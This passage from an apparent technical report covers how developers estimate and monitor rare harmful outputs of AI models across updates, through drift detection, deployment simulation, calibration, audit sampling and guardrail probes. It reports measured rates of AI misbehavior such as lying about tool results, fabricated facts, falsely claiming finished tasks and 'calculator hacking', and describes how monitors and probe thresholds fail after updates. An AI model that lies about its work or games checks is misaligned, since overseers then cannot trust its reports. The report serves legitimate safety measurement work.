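A classifier that reads the output itself may remain more useful after an update than a group rate does. If the new version produces the same kinds of harm three times as often, the odds of harm triple for every output. The risk for a flagged output in the riskier group of the earlier example then rises from 8.3% to 21%, and the ranking of outputs by risk stays the same. If the new version also words its harmful replies differently, the classifier may catch fewer of them, and the developer would need to label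 new outputs to find out.

A new system prompt becomes part of every context, so none of the old outputs has quite the right context any more. A new grader is easier to handle because it can relabel the stored outputs. Without relabeling, a change of grader can cause a false alarm. If the old grader caught 40% of harms and the new one catches 80%, the measured rate doubles even though the model hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues recomputed GPT-5's results on one set of tests because the graders had changed since its release.

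### Changes that nobody announces

A company that builds an app on someone else's model may not know that the model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways a deployed model can change, including further training, a new system prompt and quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save money. A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the new model with the latest versions of older ones, and notes that the older models' scores may differ from those published at launch.

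Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a cheap way to notice such changes. They send a model the letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to the most likely first tokens of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests from each period and test whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. In tests on 290 altered copies of five small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

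The researchers then monitored 189 models for more than four months, counting each provider's copy separately. At the six providers with the most frequent changes, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 years of combined tracking, or slightly more than one per model per year. A detection gives an app's owner a reason to label some new outputs, but it doesn't show that the harm rate changed, because switching hardware can also shift the probabilities. The method works only if the provider reveals token probabilities, as was the case for 23% of the reachable models on the gateway OpenRouter.

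Older evidence suggests that a model's safety can also shift. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months in accuracy, formatting and safety behavior. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's assistant, ran on a modified system prompt for users of the social network X. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

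An hourly test with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year if the model never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* avoids this with e-values, numbers whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. If the model stays the same, a suitable running product of e-values has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often someone checks it.

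### Giving old evidence less weight

Once the new version has produced some labeled outputs, the developer can combine them with the old ones and count the old ones for less. If each old output counts as a fraction $a$ of a new one, the estimate is

$$\hat r=\frac{a\,k_{\text{old}}+k_{\text{new}}}{a\,n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}}.$$

Suppose 10 of 100,000 old outputs were harmful, and 3 of 5,000 new ones are.

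| Weight of an old output | Harmful outputs counted | Outputs counted | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 105,000 | 0.012% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 15,000 | 0.027% |
| 0 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.06% |

The highest estimate is about five times the lowest. In the earlier example, delaying an output made sense above a risk of 0.02%, so the developer would release these outputs if it used full weight but delay them if it used one-tenth weight.

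Choosing $a$ is the partial pooling problem again, with model versions as the groups. A weight of one-tenth treats the old record as a prior equivalent to 10,000 outputs. If the old rate is 1 in 10,000, this weight is reasonable when rates typically change between versions by about as much as the old rate.

Williams and colleagues published production rates for nine kinds of disallowed content across three updates, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which give some idea of how much rates change. The median change among these 27 comparisons was a factor of 1.5. If changes follow a log-normal distribution with that median size, the old record in the example should count as very roughly 20,000 outputs. The estimate is then 0.02%, right at the threshold for a delay. This calculation treats the measured changes as real, although some are due to chance. It also makes little allowance for large jumps. The rate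 for extremist content rose 18-fold in one update, though only from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns, so the jump is probably based on a handful of cases.

The new data can also show that the weight on the old record is too high. If both versions had the same harm rate, at least 3 of the 13 harmful outputs would fall among the 5,000 new ones only about 2% of the time. If the developer is tracking one kind of harm, that is a good reason to trust the old record less. But a developer tracking 20 independent kinds would have about a 35% chance of seeing a result this unlikely in at least one of them even if nothing had changed.

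For gradual drift, the weights can shrink with age. If each week's outputs count 90% as much as the following week's, all past outputs together weigh as much as ten weeks of data at full weight. Heavier discounting adapts faster but makes the estimate less precise. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that the variance can become very large when too many weights are small. With a weekly factor of 50%, the weighted average is only as precise as an unweighted average of three weeks of data. At 5,000 labels a week and a rate of 1 in 10,000, three weeks contain an average of 1.5 harmful outputs.

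### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses past scores to set a threshold that a new case will satisfy with a chosen probability, without estimating a rate. It works whatever model produced the scores. Suppose a developer has 99 confirmed harmful outputs, each with a risk score, and flags any new output that scores at or above the tenth-lowest of these. If the next harmful output is exchangeable with the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the chance that it scores below the threshold and is missed is at most 10%.

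This guarantee doesn't give the risk of any single output, because harmless outputs, possibly a great many, can also score above the threshold. It also fails when an update makes the next harmful output different from the earlier ones. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows such a failure in data on Australian electricity use. Ordinary conformal intervals should have contained the true value 90% of the time, but for a long stretch they did so far less often, while a version that gave recent data more weight stayed close to 90%.

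They also prove a limit on the damage. If past case $i$ has a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and the cases are independent, the guaranteed probability falls by at most

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2d_i-d_i^2)}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the score distributions of past case $i$ and the new case, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. An update that changes the wording of harmful outputs therefore does not increase $d_i$ if their scores stay the same.

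Suppose 80 of the 99 harmful outputs came from the old version, and the distance between the two versions' scores is 0.1. With equal weights, the guarantee falls from 90% to about 75%. If the old outputs have a weight of 0.1, it falls only to about 85%. Without the old outputs, it stays at 90%, but the threshold depends on just 19 scores. The 90% is an average over many such sets of scores, and for any particular set, the share of harmful outputs above the threshold could easily be anywhere from 77% to 98%.

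Nobody knows the distance, because measuring it takes many harmful outputs from the new version, and a developer who had those wouldn't need the old ones. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone using the method implicitly assumes the weighted distances are small. The method's advantage is that its full guarantee still holds if nothing has changed.

When only the mix of contexts has changed, a different version of conformal prediction weights each past case by the ratio of its context's new frequency to its old one. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) builds on this approach. This weighting can correct for a large shift, but the developer has to know the ratio, which is hard to estimate for contexts as varied as conversations. Another method, by Gibbs and Candès, repeatedly compares the share of cases covered so far with the target and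 adjusts accordingly. For rare harms, it would adjust slowly, because each adjustment depends on finding another harmful output.

### Credit for an earlier version's record

Engineers who certify software for railways and nuclear plants have long argued about whether evidence from before a software change still counts after it. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the international standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too harsh. A small change can drastically reduce reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, if slightly less so.

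Other rules are more generous. American regulators can approve a medical device through a simplified process if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. Neither rule specifies how much weight to give an assessor's belief that the new system is an improvement once test results are available.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, prove that giving a new system the old system's estimated reliability can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be at least as good. Suppose the old version's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and the developer uses the same two possibilities for the new version. After 1,000 harmless outputs, a rate of 1 in 100 is almost ruled out, and the expected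 rate is about 1 in 10,000.

But the update may have improved the bad case from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. In that case, the new version is at least as safe in both cases, yet its expected rate after the same 1,000 clean outputs is about 1 in 2,800. The improvement makes the bad case harder to detect, because a test of 1,000 outputs would almost certainly reveal a rate of 1 in 100 but often doesn't reveal a rate of 1 in 1,000.

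Littlewood and colleagues therefore look for the worst case that fits what the assessor believes. If the old harm rate is known to be $p$ and the assessor has confidence $c$ that the new version is no worse, the expected new rate before testing could be as high as

$$1-c(1-p).$$

Suppose the old version is known to cause harm in 1 in 10,000 outputs, and we are 99% confident that the new version is no worse. The new version's worst-case expected rate of harm is then about 1%, because the worst case assumes that a worse version would always cause harm. A modest test greatly lowers this rate. If the new version produces 5,000 outputs without harm, the rate falls to about 1 in 9,900, or to about 1 in 6,400 if we began with only 50% confidence.

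In the 27 comparisons from Williams and colleagues, the measured rate rose 14 times, so a newer model was about as likely to be worse in a given category as to be better. Some of these rises were tiny, but the comparisons give a developer no reason to be 99% confident that a new version is no worse.

How much the old record says about the updated model also depends on the kind of change. Salako and colleagues describe a system that gains an independent safety monitor, which can stop some failures but shouldn't cause new ones. If it causes none, the new system's failures are a subset of the old system's. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is a filter that only blocks outputs. A developer who adds one has good grounds for using the old record as an upper limit on the new risk. Those grounds don't apply to retraining, because it can change the model's answer to any context.

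*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates this credit for a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter driving scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones, close to the one-tenth used above. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises the assessor's confidence that the car meets its safety target from 84% to 90%. The gain from adding more winter scenarios levels off because of the assessor's remaining doubts. The software stays the same in this example, and the researchers leave updates to future work.

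A developer can also avoid relying on the old record by releasing the new version in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for aircraft. Flight tests can't show that a new type will be safe for its whole lifetime, but they can justify confidence in a small fleet for six months. Six months of safe flying then justifies confidence in a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have since formalized the idea for self-driving cars.

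Chatbots produce evidence much faster than aircraft do. If 1 in 1,000 of ChatGPT's daily messages went to a new version, that version would produce 2.5 million outputs on its first day. If those outputs were independent and a reliable grader found no harm in them, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the harm rate of about 1 in 830,000 before the version reached other users.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

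Staged release exposes some users to the new version before anyone has measured its harm rate. Deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI, estimates this rate before release. The researchers start with real conversations between users and the previous model. In each one, they pick a user message at random, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks the reply for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for the new model.

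After release, the researchers run the same graders, with the same instructions, on the new model's real conversations. Because the graders stay the same, a gap between the forecast and the outcome can't come from a change in the definition of harm. Any errors the graders make both times will remain.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed or sensitive content, such as help with violent crime, and nine mostly covered deceptive behavior, such as lying about a tool's results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their predictions and tests in advance. Their three registered hypotheses were that the simulation would predict rates better than assuming no change from the previous model,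 that it would do better than OpenAI's existing tests, and that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of turns.

#### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's existing tests, called Challenging Prompts, consist of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. They cover nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three updates. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these comparisons. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

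The gap between 92% and 54% comes entirely from two categories. Three of the cases were updates in the extremism category, where the challenging prompts produced no violations from any model, so the prediction was no change each time. The other two cases were about help with violent wrongdoing. The result is encouraging but less general than 13 cases might suggest.

The simulation also predicted the rates themselves, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The median change in the 27 comparisons was just as large, so a developer who assumed no change would often have done about as well.

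The registered test for GPT-5.4 led to the same conclusion. It scored each forecast $p$ by how surprising it made the real result, in which $K$ of $N$ outputs were flagged:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\bigr].$$

The simulation beat the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (higher), so the study doesn't support the first hypothesis. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 turns.

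| Category | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Simulation | Old rate (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The old rate was too low by a factor of only about three.

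Common behaviors have the most influence on this score, and fabricated facts hurt the simulation's average most. The simulation would have had the better average if that category were excluded, but its average would have been much worse if the category excluded were lying about tools, where it did best. A developer may find it more useful to know that the simulation beat the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The simulation helps most in the categories that change more, but the developer can't know in advance which ones those will be.

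#### What happened to the preregistration

The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, keeping the same categories, hypotheses and scoring. The model was already public by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results.

After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes, and correcting each one made the simulation look less impressive. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a poor forecast. The other mistake had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts.

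| Version of the analysis | Probability of a result this good by chance, against the old rate | The same, against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 forecasts | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20 forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last figure is just under the usual limit of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. Their openness about this makes the study more credible. The corrections show how much one mistyped rate can matter when a test covers only 20 categories.

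The results agreed with the third hypothesis, since an audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. This conclusion assumes that the audit would detect any new behavior that occurred at least ten times. The main evidence for this assumption is one retrospective success, in which an audit of simulated conversations identified calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

#### Where the errors came from

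The simulation can be inaccurate because users send the new model different contexts, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer contexts from its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. Its answers to its own contexts should reproduce its real rates, so any gap beyond chance comes from the environment. The difference between its answers to the two sets of contexts is the effect of the change in contexts.

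The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software used in ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, the change in contexts between these models was a fairly small problem. It may be a larger one when an update gives users new things to do.

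Tools are harder to reproduce. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. They gave this model the original run, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% when the simulating model lacked these resources.

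Rates also changed while a single model was in use. In the typical category, they varied more between weeks of one deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes occurred between models. System prompt updates during the deployments may explain part of this. A harm rate measured in a model's first month may therefore be out of date by its third, even if the model's name has not changed. Williams and colleagues drew contexts from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

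#### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so the team repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent OpenAI data to a factor of 2.44 with WildChat. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

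Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models. WildChat was much less useful for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Hiding the models' private reasoning from the grader, as an outside researcher would usually have to do, raised the average error for misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

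OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-5.5, estimating that 0.056% of the model's turns would be flagged for harassment, not counting the effect of other safeguards. It warned that such estimates can be significantly biased, partly because traffic and grading systems change over time. Comparing two models on the same contexts in the same simulator may be more reliable, because some of the bias affects both. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

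#### From category rates to single outputs

All these results concern rates for whole categories. Williams and colleagues didn't test whether a risk score built on one version's outputs can rank the next version's outputs. The simulation doesn't measure query risk either, because each context gets only one new reply.

The replayed conversations could still help a developer test a score before release. The developer would score each of the new model's replies with the old classifier and group rates, and compare the scores with the labels. If 1 in 10,000 replies were harmful, replaying 100,000 contexts would produce about ten harmful replies. If most of those scored near the top, the old ranking would probably still be useful, even if every probability needed adjusting. If they were scattered throughout the ranking, the developer would have to build a new score, and ten harmful replies would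 be far too few to train it.

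## How the estimates are tested

If a developer replays 100,000 conversations with a new model and finds ten harmful replies, the developer can check where the old score ranks them. This tests the score's discrimination, or how well it ranks harmful outputs above harmless ones. It is of little use for testing calibration, or how closely the score's stated probabilities match observed frequencies, because a score can do well on either measure and fail the other.

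### Right probabilities and right order

Suppose a developer gives each of the million outputs a risk of 1 in 10,000. Because 100 of them are harmful, this score is perfectly calibrated, but every output ties with every other, so its AUROC is 0.5. (Checking calibration in many groups at once, as multicalibration does, would expose the problem.)

Another score might give each harmful output a risk of 0.2% and each harmless one 0.1%. It ranks every harmful output above every harmless one, so reviewers who read the top 1,000 would find all 100 harmful outputs. But its probabilities add up to about 1,000 harmful outputs, when only 100 are harmful. A developer who delays every output with a risk above 0.02% would delay all one million.

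For a review queue, the most direct measures of discrimination are precision and recall at the number of outputs $k$ that reviewers can read:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{harmful outputs in the top }k}{k},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{harmful outputs in the top }k}{\text{all harmful outputs}}.$$

The score that combined a detector's flags with group rates placed about 82 of the 100 harmful outputs in the top 1,000, so its precision was about 8.2% and its recall about 82%. The highest possible precision for the top 1,000 was 10%, because only 100 outputs were harmful.

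That score has an AUROC of 0.99. Another score might rank 10,000 harmless outputs first, perhaps lessons on network security, followed by all 100 harmful ones and then everything else. Each harmful output would rank above 99% of the harmless ones, so the AUROC would again be 0.99. But reviewers who read the top 1,000 outputs would find no harmful ones, because the 1% of harmless outputs ranked first is ten times what they can read.

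When one class is rare, many researchers instead recommend the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over different levels of recall. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that it is generally better and show that it can unduly favor improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. In the earlier example, it could favor improvements in the riskier group even if harm in the safer group were 200 times as severe. A developer who knows how many outputs reviewers can read doesn't need either area and can report precision and recall at that number.

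Precision and recall count every harm equally. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order of review should also depend on the impact of an error, the effort needed to check it and whether a reviewer can do anything about it.

### Scoring small probabilities

A proper scoring rule tests calibration and discrimination together. It gives each forecast a penalty, chosen so that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. If the true frequency is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the average penalty is

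$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. The logarithmic score, with a penalty of $-\log p$ for a harmful output and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one, is also proper, but it treats rare harms very differently.

| Risk given to the million outputs | Total Brier penalty | Total logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for every output | 100 | infinite |
| The base rate for every output | 99.99 | 1,021 |
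| Flags combined with group rates | 93 | 454 |

Compared with the base rate, the useful score reduces the Brier penalty by only 7% but the logarithmic penalty by 56%. The logarithmic score is therefore better for comparing estimates of rare harms, as long as the labels are accurate. If a grader wrongly labels an output harmful when its stated risk is 1 in a million, the mistake adds 13.8 to the logarithmic penalty, and 33 such mistakes would double the useful score's total penalty.

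A calibration plot shows where the probabilities are wrong. The developer sorts outputs into bins by stated risk and compares the average stated risk in each bin with the share of outputs that were harmful. With ten bins of equal width, all one million outputs would fall in the lowest bin, because the highest stated risk is 8.3%. A logarithmic scale separates them, but most bins then contain few harmful outputs. The useful score has only four values, with about 82, 8, 9 and 1 harmful outputs respectively. With 8 harmful outputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from less than half the observed rate to about twice it.

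Summaries of calibration can hide errors of this size. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. Scoring every output zero gives an expected calibration error of 0.0001 here, which is the base rate. The two classifiers in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* had errors of 0.049 and 0.045 on a test set with many positive examples. Such errors may be acceptable for common behaviors, but they are more than 400 times the base rate in this example.

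Even a good calibration plot is evidence about groups of outputs rather than single outputs. Riley and colleagues explain that the plot's confidence intervals describe the uncertainty for people with the same estimated risk.

### Outputs that nobody reads

All these measures need labels for low-scoring outputs, which reviewers seldom read. Suppose reviewers read the 1,000 highest-scoring outputs and find 60 of the 100 harmful outputs in the full set. If the developer treats every unread output as harmless, the score's recall appears to be 100% and its AUROC at least 0.999. If the other 40 harmful outputs are scattered at random through the rest of the ranking, the true AUROC is about 0.8. Repeating the same review every week would produce the same inflated figures.

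Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for evidence. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the standard remedy of randomly sampling both the documents that the search retrieved and those it didn't. The share of relevant documents among the unreviewed ones is called elusion. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), samples of 2,399 documents became customary in legal work because they estimate elusion with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. That is far too few for rare harms. Even if reviewers found no harm in 2,399 unread outputs, the upper limit under the rule of three would be about 1,250 harmful ones among the other 999,000.

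Suppose reviewers instead read 10,000 random outputs from the remaining 999,000 and find one that is harmful. The estimated number of missed harms is

$$999{,}000\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\approx100,$$

and the estimated recall is $60/(60+100)$, or 37.5%. But an estimate based on a single harmful output is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed harms runs from about 3 to 557, so recall could be anywhere from 10% to 96%. The true number, 40, is inside the interval, and the true recall is 60%.

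The reviewers were also somewhat lucky to find a harmful output. With 40 missed harms, an audit of this size finds none about 67% of the time. In that case, the developer could conclude only that there are probably fewer than 300 missed harms. To estimate the number to within about 20%, the reviewers would need to find about 25 of them, which means reading more than 600,000 outputs.

A developer can get more from the same number of readings by sampling riskier outputs more heavily. If output $i$ has a known probability $\pi_i$ of being in the sample, each harmful output found counts as $1/\pi_i$ harmful outputs:

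$$\hat M=\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}\frac{h_i}{\pi_i}.$$

This estimate is unbiased if every output has some chance of being selected. Suppose 30 of the 40 missed harms are among the 9,000 outputs ranked just below the top 1,000, and the other 10 are among the remaining 990,000. The table shows the typical error for different ways of dividing 10,000 readings.

| Readings from the next 9,000 outputs | Readings from the other 990,000 | Typical error in the number of missed harms |
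|---|---|---|
| 90 (same rate everywhere) | 9,910 | 63 |
| 1,400 | 8,600 | 36 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 45 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 99 |

Sampling the riskier outputs somewhat more often nearly halves the error, but sampling them too often makes the error larger than in a plain random sample. In the last row, a single harm from the bottom of the ranking counts as 990 harms.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest runs every day. It measures user posts, weighted by views, rather than AI outputs. Sampling posts in proportion to views times a risk score, instead of views alone, made the share of violating posts in the sample 6 to 11 times as high.

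In a simulation, using the risk score to choose which posts to sample made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but using the score's fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself. When the researchers made the score much less accurate, the interval became 63% wider, but the estimate remained unbiased. The score affects only which posts are sampled, so a poor score can't hide violations the way a ranked queue can.

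### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

An automated grader could label all one million outputs, but it would make mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct, and the measured harm rate would be about 11 times the true rate.

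If the developer knows both error rates, it can correct the total. The share of outputs that the grader flags is

$$p=\text{sensitivity}\times R+(1-\text{specificity})(1-R),$$

where $R$ is the true harm rate. Solving for $R$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, first published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat R=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

In this example, the correction gives $(0.00109-0.001)/0.899$, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate. It adjusts only the overall rate, so the developer still doesn't know which 90 of the 1,090 flags are right.

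Estimating the rate of a rare harm requires knowing the specificity almost exactly. If the developer assumes a specificity of 99.9%, the estimated harm rate is negative when the actual specificity is 99.91%, and twice the true rate when it is 99.89%. Measuring the specificity well enough to estimate the harm rate to within about 20% would require human labels for about 3 million harmless outputs.

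Developers usually have too few labeled examples to measure a grader's false positive rate precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected for grader error when estimating how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. Its grader mislabeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, which is compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. That may be precise enough for estimating how often something common occurs, but not for a harm with a base rate of 0.01%.

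A grader with low sensitivity can make failures look much rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a grader for agents that handle transactions detected only about 20% of the known patterns of failure. If such a grader had no false positives and flagged 10% of outputs, the true failure rate would be about 50%. If it flagged almost nothing, we could infer very little about the true rate. The paper warns that this 20% refers to patterns of failure, whereas the formula needs the sensitivity for single turns.

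The rates of false positives and misses can also change with the kind of output, so Dobi and colleagues measure them on samples drawn in the same way as the main sample. They point out that false positives usually matter more than misses when violations are rare. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the correction once false positives exceed about a tenth of that rate.

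### A few human labels and many automated ones

Another method avoids estimating the two error rates. Prediction-powered inference starts with the harm rate in a small random sample that people have labeled, and adjusts it using the grader's labels for all the outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a version that amounts to

$$\hat R=\bar h_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\bigl(\bar g_{\text{all}}-\bar g_{\text{sample}}\bigr).$$

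Here $\bar h_{\text{sample}}$ is the harm rate in the sample according to people, and $\bar g_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{sample}}$ are the shares that the grader flags among all outputs and in the sample. If the grader flags a smaller share of the sample than of all outputs, the sample probably contains too few harmful outputs, so the estimate goes up. The grader's average error affects both shares equally and cancels out. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the grader agrees with people.

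How much this helps with rare harms depends mostly on the grader's false positives. With the grader from the example and 10,000 human labels, the best weight is about 0.08, and the estimate is as precise as one from 10,800 human labels alone. If the grader had the same sensitivity but no false positives, the estimate would be as precise as one from about 90,000 human labels alone.

With the original grader, a developer would do better to have people check its flags. If they read all 1,090 flagged outputs and 8,910 random unflagged ones, the typical error in the estimated number of harmful outputs is 33, compared with about 100 if they read 10,000 outputs chosen at random. Checking the flags also identifies 90 of the harmful outputs, which a corrected rate can't do.

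The same idea can help a developer notice when a deployed model gets worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested it on a small model that answers questions. The model's true risk exceeded the allowed level at step 280. An alarm that combined human and automated labels went off at about step 500, a modest improvement over the standard method's alarm, which went off at step 530.

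### Dividing the data

Developers should test a score on outputs that weren't used to build it, but splitting the data into training and test sets at random isn't enough. If one user prompted 80 of the 100 harmful outputs, as in the earlier example, a random half of the data would contain about 40 of them, along with about 10 from other people. A classifier that only learned to recognize that user's requests would find about 80% of the harmful outputs in the test set, but none of those from other people.

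The developer can prevent this by keeping all outputs from the same user, conversation or template on one side of the split. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* similarly keeps together all responses generated from one test case. The developer should also treat each group as a unit when calculating confidence intervals, because outputs within a group tend to be correlated, which reduces the effective sample size (the design effect).

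The developer needs to split the data by time because they will use the score on future outputs. They should train the score on outputs from before a cutoff date, using only the labels that existed on that date, and test it on later outputs. If users typically report a harm three weeks after it happens, training on reports that arrived after the cutoff would use information that won't be available in practice.

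Splitting the data by model version tests whether the score still works after the model is updated, and the result can differ between ranking outputs and applying a threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model and left the probe unchanged.

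The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by half or more in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed these changes. These probes classify prompts, so the experiment is evidence about scores for contexts, but thresholds for outputs could shift in the same way.

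Shire and Kim also found a way to correct the threshold without new labels. They ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and moved the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of them. This returned the false positive rate to its target in all nine tests in the first phase of the study. A developer still needs labeled harmful examples to find out whether the probe catches as many harmful prompts as before.

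Choosing a threshold requires separate data, because a threshold tuned on the test data will look better than it is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used one set of prompts to choose thresholds for detecting cyberattack requests, then tested them on a deliberately different set. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Randomly splitting the short prompts into training and test sets couldn't have revealed this weakness.

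When harms are rare, these divisions leave few harmful outputs to test on. A developer can reuse the data by training on January to March and testing on April, then training on January to April and testing on May, and so on. Each test then uses a score built only from earlier outputs.

### When acting on a score changes the outcome

Test results are also misleading if the developer has already acted on the score. Suppose the developer blocks the 990 flagged outputs in the riskier group and records harm only when users complain. The 82 harmful outputs among them never reach anyone, so the record contains at most 18 harms, all from outputs with low scores. The blocked outputs, which had a stated risk of 8.3%, appear harmless in the record. A classifier retrained on these records would associate their features with safety, and the developer would start releasing similar outputs.

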